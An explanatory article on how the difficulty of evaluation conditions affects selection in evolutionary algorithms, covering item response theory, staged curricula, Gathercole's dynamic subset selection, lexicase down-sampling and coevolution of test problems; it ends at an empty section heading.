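# Choosing evaluation conditions for evolutionary algorithms: how to keep tests neither too easy nor too hard

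## How evaluation conditions shape selection

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly makes random changes to them, scores each one on the task, and selects the high scorers as parents of the next generation. Nobody has to specify how a good solution works. Because only the scores guide the search, the conditions under which candidates are scored largely determine what evolves.

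One standard test, the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, for example, simulates a two-legged robot with four joints, either on slightly uneven ground or, in a "hardcore" version, among ladders, stumps and pitfalls. Milano and Nolfi (2021), in *Automated curriculum learning for embodied agents*, evolved controllers for the hardcore version. Each controller was a neural network with 24 inputs (the robot's posture, its speed, the contact of its feet and range-finder readings of the ground ahead), 64 internal neurons and four outputs that set the torque on the joints. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the network has 1,792 connection weights, and a candidate is a list of those numbers. Neuroevolution is the evolution of such weights, and sometimes of the network's structure too. In games, according to *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (Togelius, Khalifa and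 colleagues, 2023), the program turns the list into a network, has the network play, and scores it on how well it played.

The walking robot's course has five obstacles in a row, each of which can be one of five types, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible courses. Each course is an evaluation condition, meaning a setting in which the algorithm scores an agent. An episode is one attempt by one robot at one course. The robot earns up to 300 points for distance and loses 100 if it falls. Its fitness is its average score over several episodes.

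The simpler of the two algorithms that Milano and Nolfi used replaces the worse half of the population each generation with slightly altered copies of the better half. The other, OpenAI-ES, keeps a single parent, scores many altered copies of it, and shifts the parent's weights towards the alterations associated with high fitness. Both algorithms rank the agents by fitness. If every robot completes the whole course, or every robot falls over at the start, the ranking is arbitrary and the next generation is no better than a random draw from the current one. Selection depends on a selection signal, meaning differences in fitness that reflect real differences in ability.

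Whether a course provides that signal depends on how capable the robots walking it are. A wide hole may stop every robot in generation 10 and none in generation 1,000. The useful measure is therefore relative difficulty, meaning how badly the current agents do in a condition, rather than any fixed property of the hole. Milano and Nolfi say that conditions should be hard enough to exert selective pressure and easy enough that a random change occasionally produces progress.

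### Scheduling, selecting and generating

An experimenter can control difficulty by scheduling the conditions in advance, such as flat ground for the first hundred generations, then small stumps, then all the obstacles. Togelius and colleagues give the example of sorting mazes by the distance from start to goal and introducing the longer ones later. This takes little effort, but the experimenter has to guess what the agents will find hard. Milano and Nolfi object that tasks may be hard in several different ways, and it isn't obvious whether a wide hole should come before or after a tall stump.

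Selecting conditions relies on measured difficulty instead of a guess. The algorithm picks from a fixed set of conditions (all 3,125 courses, for instance) according to how recent agents have performed. This requires collecting enough results to know how hard each condition currently is, and the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of features that vary.

A program can also generate new conditions during the run, perhaps by raising a stump or widening a hole, and keep those that meet some criterion. Methods that evolve opponents or test problems also generate conditions. A generator can still challenge agents that have become too good for every condition in a fixed set, but it can also produce useless conditions. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a generator designed only to lower the agent's score often makes levels that are impossible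 to solve.

### Why middling difficulty helps

A small calculation shows what the right difficulty is worth. Suppose that each episode ends in a pass or a fail, and that an agent of skill s passes a condition of difficulty d with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d))).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. An agent whose skill equals the difficulty passes half the time. It would pass about 95% of the time with three more units of skill and about 5% with three fewer. Educational testers have long used such curves in item response theory to work out which exam questions reveal most about a student.

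The slope of the logistic curve at any point is p(1−p). A small gain in skill, δ, therefore raises the pass rate by about δp(1−p). That is the signal. The noise comes from the luck of a single episode: a result that counts as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Dividing signal by noise gives

δp(1−p) / √(p(1−p)) = δ√(p(1−p)),

which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1.

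If two robots differ in skill by δ = 0.2, the stronger one passes about 55% of the time on a course that the weaker one passes half the time. The gap shrinks to about one percentage point on a harder course, where the weaker robot passes 5% of the time and the stronger one about 6%. Results also vary less on the harder course, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gap. The number of episodes needed to separate the robots by a given number of standard errors is proportional to 1/(δ²p(1−p)), where p is the pass rate. A gap of two standard errors takes about 800 episodes per robot on the middling course and about 4,200 on the hard one. The ratio between them is 0.25/0.0475, or roughly 5.3, for any δ. A course that the robots pass 95% of the time takes about as many episodes as the hard one.

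No practical run evaluates one robot for 800 episodes. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, gave each hardcore walker ten episodes. With so few, luck mostly decides any single comparison between similar agents. Evolution progresses only because the better agent wins slightly more often, and that advantage adds up over many agents and generations. Conditions that are too easy or too hard weaken the advantage but take just as much computing time.

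The square of the signal-to-noise ratio per unit of skill is p(1−p), which statisticians call the Fisher information of a pass-or-fail item under this model. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which questions to put to a language model. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information, so a few well-matched questions can measure ability as precisely as many badly matched ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a model that improves steadily over 50 checkpoints and found that the most informative questions in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. The most informative courses shift in the same way for a population of walkers that improves over a run, so most courses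 well matched to generation 10 will reveal little about generation 1,000.

### The coin flip

A pass rate of one half does not guarantee that a test is useful for selection. Suppose a random gust knocks over half the robots on a course, however well they walk. The pass rate is 0.5 and the results vary as much as pass-or-fail results can, but they provide no selection signal because walking better does not raise the chance of passing.

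The derivation above assumed that the pass rate rises equally steeply with skill under every condition, which left out the gusty course. Item response theory drops that assumption by adding a discrimination parameter, *a*, which sets the steepness and is zero for the gusty course. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes *a*δ√(p(1−p)), and the information becomes *a*²p(1−p). *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this information as the variability of the responses weighted by the square of the discrimination, so doubling *a* quadruples it.

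Real tests contain items of this sort. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions in their benchmarks had the wrong answer in the marking scheme. Balkır and colleagues remove questions on which weaker models score higher than stronger ones. Both checks require results from agents whose ability is known from other evidence, which a pass rate alone can't provide. Rutherford and colleagues choose training levels by the score p(1−p), which they call learnability. Partly because of this limitation, they confine the method to deterministic environments with pass-or-fail outcomes, where the most obvious source of pure luck, such as gusts in the simulator, is absent.

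### What rests on the logistic curve

Several of these results hold for any pass-or-fail condition. The noise of one episode is √(p(1−p)) however success depends on skill. A condition cannot distinguish between candidates if they all pass, if they all fail, or if the outcome is a coin flip unrelated to skill. The exact peak at 0.5, the symmetry between too easy and too hard, and the figure of 5.3 depend on the logistic curve.

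The walker shows how much they can change. Suppose the robot has to clear five obstacles in a row to pass, the obstacles are independent and equally hard, and the chance of clearing each one follows the logistic curve. The pass rate for the course is then the fifth power of the pass rate for one obstacle, and the same signal-to-noise ratio peaks at a course pass rate of about 28%. The table compares the two cases by the number of episodes needed to tell the same two agents apart, with the number at a 50% pass rate set to 1 in each column.

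| Pass rate | Single logistic condition | Five logistic obstacles in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 8.5 |

The asymmetry arises because a robot that finishes 5% of such courses still clears each obstacle about 55% of the time, so the obstacles are well matched to it even though it rarely finishes. A robot that finishes 95% of them clears each obstacle 99% of the time and has almost no room to show improvement. Other departures move the peak toward higher pass rates. If an agent with no skill would pass a quarter of the time, as a guesser does on a four-option exam question, the best pass rate is about 68%.

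Graded scores can distinguish between two robots that both fail, since one that falls at the third stump has travelled farther than one that falls at the first. Balkır and colleagues extend the model to scores between 0 and 1 by assuming that the noise shrinks towards both ends of the scale, as it does for pass-or-fail results. Their working formula again peaks in the middle. It omits a second term, but including that term would not have changed the order of the items in eight of their nine combinations of data set and scoring metric.

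*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also arrives at one half, from quite different premises. It models how quickly a reinforcement learning method reduces a language model's share of wrong answers to a question. If the marking is free of errors, the speed is proportional to [p(1−p)]^(3/2), where p is that share, and peaks at p = 0.5. If marking errors are more common in one direction than the other, the peak moves but stays at an intermediate value. So there is good reason to prefer conditions that agents sometimes pass and sometimes fail, but much less reason to aim for exactly 50%.

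### Luck in the draw of conditions

So far both agents have faced the same condition. The simplest procedure, however, draws conditions at random for each agent, which adds another kind of luck. Suppose the current robots pass an easy course 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and each robot gets two episodes on courses drawn at random. Even if the robots are identical, one in four will get the easy course twice, for an expected fitness of 0.9, and another one in four will get the hard course twice, for an expected fitness of 0.1. The draw of the course accounts for 0.16 of the 0.25 variance in a single episode's result, and everything that happens on the course accounts for the other 0.09.

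Milano and Nolfi (2022) studied a simulated volleyball game between two players. Early in evolution hardly any agent can intercept the ball, so an agent's score depends mainly on how often the ball happens to be launched towards its side, and at what angle and speed. OpenAI-ES failed to evolve good players until the experimenters made every second launch a mirror image of the one before, which gave both sides the same share of difficult balls without narrowing the range of launches. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded on the unmodified game. Milano and Nolfi attribute this to the way PPO compares each result with the score it predicts for that situation.

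An algorithm that scores each agent only once also tends to promote lucky ones. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) used evolutionary search to design chains of small language models that write code. Each generation was tested on 25 problems, so one lucky solution raised a score by four points. The main configurations scored 5–7% lower when they were re-run and averaged over five runs. The design that did best on re-testing did not come from the search run with the highest fitness.

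Testing each agent over more episodes reduces both sorts of luck, but a fixed budget then allows fewer generations. In *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018) evolved controllers that balance two poles on a moving cart from varied starting positions, with a budget of 32 million episodes per run. With xNES, one of five algorithms they compared, performance in new conditions (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.087 with one episode per agent to 0.607 with 100. It fell to 0.517 with 1,000 because the budget allowed too few generations.

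A remedy that takes less computation is to give all agents in a generation the same conditions. No agent then gains an advantage by drawing easier conditions, to the extent that what is easy for one agent is easy for the others. But selection may keep favouring agents that happen to suit that particular set. Pagliuca and Nolfi therefore changed the shared set during the run, which improved the performance of four of their five algorithms. With CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, performance was 0.364 when the set never changed, 0.571 when it changed every 25 generations and 0.455 when it changed every generation. The exception was NEAT, which evolves the structure of the network as well as its weights. Agents in the same generation shared conditions in every case, so these figures measure the effect of changing the set, not of sharing it.

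Milano and Nolfi tested the effect of shared conditions more directly in 2022. OpenAI-ES makes altered copies of a parent in pairs, adding a random change to the parent for one copy and subtracting the same change for the other. Milano and Nolfi gave both copies in a pair the same conditions but varied the conditions between pairs. Over ten runs of each algorithm, this version evolved significantly better volleyball players than the standard one.

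The alternative is to give each agent its own conditions but the same mix of difficulties. In the two-course example, every robot gets one easy course and one hard one. This removes the same 0.16 of variance and tests the population on more courses. If 40 agents have ten episodes each, a generation sees ten courses when everyone shares them and up to 400 when each agent draws its own. But an even mix depends on accurate difficulty estimates, which come from earlier agents and go out of date as the population improves. Two courses of equal average difficulty may also suit different robots. Milano and Nolfi's 2021 method builds such a mix by using recent fitness to choose from a fixed set of conditions, and in pole balancing an even mix alone beat random draws. They did not compare it with shared conditions, so which of the two remedies works better remains open.

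## The 1990s: fixed schedules and weights on failed cases

A demanding task may provide no selection signal at the start of a run, when every candidate is a random network. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, ran into this problem with a real robot that hung from a gantry and used a small camera to find and approach a white paper target on the wall of a dark arena. The only visual input to its neural network was the brightness of three patches of the camera image. Evolution set the position and size of these patches and the wiring of the network. Scoring one generation of 30 controllers took about an hour and a half, and two runs from random starting populations made little progress in 15 generations. Scores in a random first generation were mostly noise, so the experimenters judged the behaviour by eye, picked one controller that looked promising, and started again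 with a population of copies of it.

From there they used incremental evolution, which means evolving a population on an easy version of a task and then continuing with it on a harder one. The easy target was a strip of white paper 150 cm wide. The robot started in a far corner, facing a different way in each of four trials, and its fitness was the worst of its four scores. After 12 generations they replaced the strip with a target 22 cm wide. Within six more generations they had a controller that could reach the small target from widely varying starting positions, even when they moved the target, shrank it or changed its shape. The controller also followed a white cylinder that they pushed around the arena, although it had evolved with only stationary targets.

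A comparison run began with the same copied controller but used the small target from the start. It reached good scores after 15 generations, compared with 18 for the two stages together, so the easy stage did not make evolution quicker. The easy stage may have made the result more general, since the directly evolved controllers did much worse on varied versions of the task. But this compares only two runs, and Harvey and colleagues say they don't have enough data for a statistically significant result.

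They also found that when they switched from the wide strip to the small target, the best controller for the strip did very poorly, and another member of the same population did best. They would have lost that member if they had carried forward only the best controller for the strip.

Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997), in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*, evolved pursuers in a simulated chase, increasing the prey's speed and head start from one stage to the next. Evolution on the full task from the start tended to settle on mechanical habits such as moving back and forth, while staged evolution produced more effective and more general pursuers. Because a converged population can be slow to adapt to a new task, their algorithm evolved modifications to the existing solution at each change of stage.

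### Who decides what is easy

In both experiments, people ordered the stages and decided when to move on. The order was fairly obvious for the paper targets, because a wide strip is easier to see than a narrow one. The chase had two settings that made it harder, speed and the head start, and the task does not determine which should go up first. Milano and Nolfi raise the same question about the wide hole and the tall stump. A stage that looks like a step towards the goal may also prepare the population for something else.

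In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) evolve 32-byte programs for the Z80, an old 8-bit processor with no multiplication instruction. The programs start as random bytes, and the system never copies them. A program spreads only if its own code happens to write it over another program when the two run together. The system also tests whether each program correctly calculates a given polynomial for three random whole numbers from 0 to 15. Programs that pass run with a partner more often, which gives them more chances to copy themselves.

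Cicala and colleagues compared two schedules, each with 524,288 programs that all worked on the same polynomial at any one time. The first schedule goes from easier to harder as a person might rank the tasks:

n → n² → n³ → n³ + n → n³ + n² + n → n³ + n² + n + 3

The second leaves out the pure square and cube:

2n → n² + n → 2n² + n → n³ + n² + n → n³ + n² + n + 3

The rule for advancing was the same in both. Every 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one round of mutation, testing and pairing), the system checked whether at least one program gave the right answer for all 16 inputs. If one did, the whole population moved on to the next polynomial. This is an easy test to pass, and one success among half a million programs doesn't mean that the ability has spread. Programs that solved the current task ran with a partner with probability 1, and those that solved neither the current task nor the previous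 one did so with a fixed probability of 0.3. Programs that could still solve the previous task had a probability of 0.65, to keep the population from losing that ability. For programs that solved either task, the system reduced the probability in proportion to their running time.

With the same computing budget, the second schedule did markedly better on the quadratic and cubic tasks. Cicala and colleagues describe the simple schedule as a failure.

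The evolved programs suggest one reason why n² was a harder task on this processor than n² + n, even though n² is the simpler formula. Since n² + n equals n(n + 1), a program that can't multiply can compute it by adding n to a running total n + 1 times. In a variant of the experiment where the system did the copying, one evolved program computed n² + n in eight bytes. The program for n² needed nine, because it computed n² + n first and then subtracted n.

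Cicala and colleagues derived the second schedule from runs that had no schedule, so it was not a guess either. They divided the same number of programs into 32 groups and gave each group its own polynomial. Most pairings were between neighbours in the same group, but 5% drew a partner from the whole population, so code that worked on one task could reach a group working on another. Over 2,000 runs, the researchers traced which solved group had most recently passed material to each newly successful one, and they built the schedule from a common path. The equal budgets do not count the computation used in those 2,000 runs. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing is also imperfect, because a lineage can pass through a solved group and later succeed with code that derives little from that group.

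The divided population is better evidence for stepping stones than the single robot comparison. It solved most quadratic tasks in roughly 50–60% of runs and the cubic ones in 4–7%. When Cicala and colleagues devoted the entire population to one polynomial from the start, which gave each task 32 times as many programs, it solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Groups that never exchanged programs solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. So simple tasks helped with hard ones when programs could move between them, and the experimenters did not have to know the order beforehand.

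### Stages that save computing

Some recent systems that use language models to rewrite code also test in stages, but for a different purpose. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets the user arrange tests in order of difficulty, and a new program moves on to the next set only if it did well enough on the earlier ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, repeatedly modifies its own coding agent. It first tests each modified agent on a few coding tasks, then runs the larger test sets only on the agents that do well.

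The early tests in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine save computing by screening every new candidate, from the first generation to the last. The wide paper strip made the task easier to learn by changing which controllers became parents, since for 12 generations a robot could succeed without being able to find a small target. If the early tests predict the later results well, screening favors the same candidates as full testing would, but if they predict badly, it throws out candidates that would have excelled on the harder tests.

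Limited error fitness, described in Gathercole's *An Investigation of Supervised Learning in Genetic Programming* (1998), saves computing and adjusts the difficulty at the same time. Genetic programming evolves computer programs, and usually evaluates them on test cases, each consisting of an input and the right answer. Limited error fitness runs every program through the cases in a set order and stops when the program exceeds a set number of errors, so a poor program takes little computing to score. The cases it has not reached count as wrong.

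The error limit and the order then depend on the best program of the previous generation. When that program has stopped improving, the limit drops by one if the program reaches the end of the list and rises by one if it doesn't. The easiest case also moves to the back of the list, which brings harder ones forward. The schedule can therefore make the tests easier as well as harder, and nobody has to write out its stages.

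Gathercole tested limited error fitness on the parity problem, in which a program has to report whether an even number of its inputs are true. With six inputs there are 64 cases. Ordinary genetic programming with populations of 100 to 800 never solved the six-input problem within 4,000 generations, and it also failed on the seven-input problem within 8,000. With limited error fitness, a population of 400 solved both, although some runs took several thousand generations. Gathercole made only about 50 runs in all, too few for sound statistics.

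Timing mattered here too. If the algorithm changed the limit too soon, the population had no time to adapt. If it waited too long to relax a limit that was too strict, the population adapted so closely to the current version of the problem that it lost the variety needed for earlier ones, which usually set it back many generations.

### Drawing the failed cases more often

Gathercole's other method, dynamic subset selection, has no stages. Gathercole and Peter Ross published it in 1994, and Gathercole's thesis describes it in full. In each generation, the algorithm tests programs on a new, small subset of the training cases. It favours cases that many programs got wrong and cases that it has not used for a while.

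Every case has a weight

W = Dᵈ + Aᵃ

where D is its difficulty, meaning the number of programs that failed it when it was last in the subset, and A is its age, meaning the number of generations since then. The exponents d and a set the balance between the two. The chance of selecting the case is

S × W / (the sum of all the weights)

where S is the intended size of the subset. The algorithm draws a separate random number for each case, so the actual size varies around S, and any case whose chance comes out above 1 is certain to be in. A selected case has its difficulty reset to 0 and its age to 1, and its difficulty then goes up by one for each program that fails it. An unselected case keeps its old difficulty and gets one generation older.

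Suppose a population of 1,000 programs has four training cases, two of which should be in use at a time. Gathercole's exponents, 1 for difficulty and 3.5 for age, give the following weights.

| Case | Difficulty | Age | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1 | 601 | 63% |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 51 | 5% |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 917 | 96% |
| 4 | 300 | 3 | 347 | 36% |

Case 3 is the most likely to be selected. It is the easiest of the four but has gone unused the longest. Suppose the draw selects cases 1 and 3, and 550 programs fail case 1 while 20 fail case 3. Those counts become the two cases' new difficulties, and both cases now have an age of 1. Cases 2 and 4 keep their difficulties of 50 and 300, but their ages are now 2 and 4. The new weights for cases 1 to 4 are 551, 61, 21 and 428. Case 1 is certain to be in the next subset, case 4 has an 81% chance, case 2 has a 12% chance,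 and case 3 has a 4% chance.

Without the age term, case 3 would have started with about a 2% chance of selection per generation, an average wait of nearly 50 generations. A case that no program had failed would have had a weight of zero and never returned. This would be a problem because the stored difficulty describes how an earlier generation did, and the population has changed since. Mutations can destroy an ability that no case in the current subset tests, and a case that does test it would still count as easy until it was re-tested. The age term limits how out of date a difficulty estimate can get. Difficulty can't exceed the population size, while age to the power of 3.5 grows without limit, so every case returns eventually.

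How soon an unused case returns depends on the population size. Gathercole chose the exponents for a population of 10,000, where a case that every program fails weighs about as much as one unused for 14 or 15 generations. With the same exponents and a population of 100, a case unused for four generations outweighs one that every program fails. The method seems to tolerate a wide range of settings, although too strong an age term can make difficulty matter little. In one run with 5,000 programs, the average age term was larger than the average difficulty term, so the algorithm mostly rotated through the training set and brought the hard cases back sooner.

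### What the subsets saved

The main test was a set of thyroid patients' records, with 3,772 training cases and 3,428 held-out cases. The programs had to classify thyroids as normal or abnormal using 21 measurements. More than 92% of the patients were normal, so a program that always output "normal" would have been right that often.

Gathercole compared dynamic subsets with two simpler kinds. The random subset gave every case the same chance of selection in each generation. The historical subset was fixed and contained all 545 cases that the best program of any generation had got wrong in seven earlier runs. Abnormal patients made up 47% of it, compared with 7% of the full training set. All runs in the table had a population of 5,000.

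| Cases used | Cases per generation | Generations | Evaluations (millions) | Held-out cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,772 | 60 | 1,130 | 99.0% |
| Dynamic subset | about 400 | 117 | 230 | 99.0% |
| Random subset | about 400 | 124 | 250 | 98.4% |
| Historical subset | 545 | 57 | 160 | 98.7% |

Training on the dynamic subset matched training on the full set with about a fifth of the evaluations. This made it practical to double the population to 10,000, which raised accuracy to 99.3% using 270 million evaluations. Gathercole could not complete a run of that size with all the cases in a reasonable time.

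Most of the saving in computation comes from using a subset at all, since random subsets needed about as little. Favoring old and difficult cases gave an error rate 0.6 percentage points lower, or about 20 fewer mistakes on the held-out cases. A difference of that size could be luck, because each row reports a single run that Gathercole considered typical, and the run with random subsets was still improving when it ended. The historical subset appears to need the least computation only because its total leaves out the seven earlier runs.

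The subsets also improved results on a second problem, in which programs had to recognise which of 958 final positions in noughts and crosses were wins for the first player. Populations of 1,000 and 2,000 eventually got every position right when tested on about 200 positions per generation, but stopped at 90.6% and 96.2% when tested on all 958, after roughly three times as many evaluations. Gathercole attributes this to hard positions returning until the population can deal with them. But Gathercole did not test random subsets on this problem, and changing the cases may have helped regardless of which ones the algorithm picked. Gathercole suspects that a constantly changing subset keeps a population from getting stuck, and Pagliuca and Nolfi later found that changing the shared conditions during a run improved four of their five algorithms.

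The difficulty term is largest for a case that every program fails, even though such a case provides no selection signal. The age term can't fix this. In noughts and crosses the harm is limited, because every position has a right answer that the programs can find. But a patient record labelled with the wrong diagnosis would keep taking up a place in the subset for the whole run.

### Making hard cases count for more

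Gathercole also tried basing the fitness score on the total difficulty of the cases a program got wrong, rather than the number of mistakes. A mistake on a case that most programs failed therefore counted more than a mistake on an easy one. The first runs looked promising, but there were too few to measure the benefit.

Ten years later, Klein and Spector (2008), in *Genetic Programming with Historically Assessed Hardness*, tested the same idea in 1,872 runs. Their fitness score is a total of errors, so lower is better. If p is the pass rate of a case, meaning the share of programs that solved it, their "difference" rule multiplies the error on that case by

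1.01 − p

and their "quotient" rule divides it by

1 + pN

where N is the size of the population. Under both rules an error costs more on a case that few programs solve. Unlike subset selection, this does not reduce the number of evaluations per generation, because every program still runs on every case.

The task was again parity, on 64 lists of 8 to 12 true-or-false values. The programming language had no ready-made loops, so programs had to evolve a way of working through a list. Each run had 5,000 programs and up to 300 generations. With ordinary scoring, 21% of runs found a solution. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded with pass rates from various sources. Klein and Spector did not report results for the difference rule with the current generation.

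| Source of the pass rates | Difference rule | Quotient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 77% | 69% |
| Current generation | – | 72% |
| All earlier generations of the run | 68% | 60% |
| A separate run | 21% | 24% |

In the bottom row, which is the most informative, Klein and Spector took pass rates from a separate run of the same problem, with the same 64 lists. Both rules did only slightly better than ordinary scoring, in success rate and in the average error of the best programs. Klein and Spector infer that part of a case's difficulty carries over from run to run. But the larger gain in success rate, under the quotient rule, is only about one standard error, whereas either rule roughly tripled the success rate when the pass rates came from the population's own previous generation. Averaging over the whole history of the run gave a success rate about nine percentage points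 lower than using the latest generation alone, under both rules. These results are good evidence that relative difficulty is what matters, and that estimates of it quickly become outdated. Milano and Nolfi's 2021 method, which estimates the difficulty of a condition from recent fitness, depends on the same idea.

The two rules also differ in which cases they emphasise. The influence of a pass-or-fail case on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its results, √(p(1−p)). With ordinary scoring all the weights are equal, and the most influential case is one that half the population solves. The difference rule makes the product roughly

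(1 − p)√(p(1−p)),

which peaks when a quarter of the population solves the case. An unsolved case has the highest weight of all, but it adds the same penalty to every program's total and so leaves the ranking unchanged. In a subset, it would have taken the place of a more useful case.

The quotient rule peaks at p = 1/N, a case that exactly one program in 5,000 can solve, so it gives its greatest reward to lone specialists. For pass-or-fail problems, the quotient rule with pass rates from the current generation is nearly identical to implicit fitness sharing, an older technique in which programs that solve the same case share the credit for it. Klein and Spector object that a program with a few rare successes can then outrank one that performs far better overall. That may be why the difference rule did better in both within-run comparisons, by about eight percentage points each time, although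 each gap is only about two standard errors.

### Choosing cases that disagree

Lexicase selection, which Spector and colleagues developed, compares programs one case at a time instead of adding up a score. To choose a parent, it puts the cases in random order and keeps only the programs that did best on the first case, then those among them that did best on the second, and so on until one program is left or the cases run out. A program that is excellent on a few unusual cases can become a parent if those cases happen to come first. Testing every program on every case takes a lot of computation, so a common variant uses a random subset in each generation. The subset may leave out an important case for many generations, or include several that all test the same thing.

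Informed down-sampling periodically tests a sample of the population on all the training cases and records which programs solve which cases. It then chooses a subset of cases whose patterns of success differ as much as possible. Two cases solved by exactly the same programs count as duplicates, even if both are hard. Cases that no program in the sample solves also count as duplicates, so they fill only one place in the subset until the distinct cases run out. The periodic re-testing serves the same purpose as Gathercole's age term, since it refreshes the information about cases that have not been in use.

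Boldi, Briesch and colleagues introduced the method in *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023). They tested it with two genetic programming systems on problems that require writing a short program from examples, and it significantly outperformed random subsets. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) tested whether other methods of selecting parents would benefit too. Random subsets helped with all of them, given the same computing budget. Informed subsets brought a significant further improvement only when the selection method itself preserved diversity, as lexicase selection and implicit fitness sharing do.

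## The 1990s: problems that evolve with their solvers

Gathercole's subsets and Klein and Spector's weights both start from a list of cases written in advance. Coevolution makes the problems a second population that reproduces with mutations, as the solvers do. Each individual's fitness depends on how it does against the other population. As the solvers improve, harder problems can appear without anyone writing them.

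Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried this on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, called exchanges, for putting numbers in order. Each exchange compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim is to use as few exchanges as possible. For 16 numbers, the record fell from 65 exchanges in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and twice, experts thought the record was the best possible before somebody beat it.

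Sorting networks are easy to test, because a network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence. For 16 inputs that means 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests. However, most tests reveal little. For example, a network for three numbers can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, it fails on only one of the eight possible sequences of zeros and ones (1, 1, 0), so a test drawn at random will miss the fault seven times out of eight.

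Hillis first evolved sorting networks against random samples of test cases. He arranged a population of 65,536 networks on a grid, where the better-scoring half became parents and mated with near neighbours. Each network had between 60 and 120 exchanges. Initially, the first 32 were the ones that begin most of the best known networks, and the rest were random. The best network from runs of up to 5,000 generations had 65 exchanges. Populations tended to settle on a reasonable design that they could improve only by first making it worse. Much of the testing was also wasted, because after the first few generations almost every viable network passed most of the tests.

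Hillis then added a second population, the "parasites", to the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases. It was tested against the network at the same place on the grid and scored a point for every case the network failed to sort. When a flawed design spread, parasites that exposed the flaw spread after it, so the design could not dominate for long. The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges, four fewer than the best without parasites and one more than the record.

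Hillis says that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives figures only for the best network of each kind. Some of these runs lasted tens of thousands of generations, but the extra time probably explains little of the gain, because populations facing fixed criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred. It is harder to tell how much of the gain depended on the tests evolving, since merely changing the tests helped in pole balancing. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but gives no results for either.

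### Why unsolvable problems win

A parasite that earns a point each time a solver fails has an expected reward of 1 − p per contest, where p is the solvers' pass rate. The reward is highest at p = 0, when every solver fails and the test gives no selection signal. A problem that half the solvers can solve may separate them well, but it earns only half as much as one that none can solve.

Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, describes how problems can become too hard for every solver. Suppose that most problems defeat every solver. The few that some solvers can beat are the only ones that show which solvers are better, but they have the lowest fitness and leave the fewest offspring, so the next generation contains even fewer of them. Eventually every solver fails every problem, and both populations change at random. This is called disengagement, and it became a research subject of its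 own after 2000.

The risk grows when one side has the easier job. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) points out that in sorting, it is easier at first to find a list that is difficult to sort than a sorter that is difficult to defeat. Hillis's task had some protection against this because no list is impossible to sort, and a network that fails some of a parasite's cases still gets credit for the others. A task with a single pass-or-fail result and a low chance of success has neither safeguard.

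### Shared rewards and a phantom opponent

Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, tested three techniques on the game of Nim and on three-dimensional noughts and crosses. The first, competitive fitness sharing, makes each opponent worth one point and divides that point among everyone who beats it. For solvers, this amounts to implicit fitness sharing. If 25 solvers beat a problem, each gets 0.04 points, so one victory that no other solver achieves is worth as much as 25 victories that are each shared with 24 others.

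The second technique, shared sampling, chooses a varied set of strong opponents to test against. The third, the hall of fame, keeps the best individual from each past generation and uses some of them as opponents. Like Gathercole's age term, it helps keep solvers from losing old abilities. Cartlidge objects that the hall grows throughout a run, so it takes more computing and can leave solvers facing mostly opponents that no longer evolve.

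Sharing can also be applied to the problems, with each solver worth one point, split equally among the problems that defeat it. But no problem can score higher than an unbeatable one, because it gets a share of every solver's point, while other problems get shares only from the solvers they defeat.

Rosin's doctoral thesis, also from 1997, added a "phantom parasite" to deal with this. The phantom is an imaginary extra opponent that beats any problem that defeats every real solver, and loses to any problem that at least one real solver can beat.

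Suppose there are 50 solvers and 50 problems, and that 49 of the problems are unbeatable while the last one loses to a single solver. If the phantom's point is shared like any other, each unbeatable problem scores about 1.00. The beatable one scores 1.98, with 0.98 from the real solvers and the phantom's whole point. If reproduction is proportional to fitness, it will have about twice as many offspring as each unbeatable problem. Now suppose only one problem is unbeatable and each of the other 49 loses to a different solver. The phantom's point is split 49 ways, and all 50 problems score 1.02. The phantom gives beatable problems a large advantage when they are very rare and almost none when they are common.

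The phantom parasite does little to favour problems of middling difficulty. As Cartlidge notes, a problem's fitness still rises with the number of contests it wins, except that winning the last one brings no advantage.

### Easier starting patterns for the majority task

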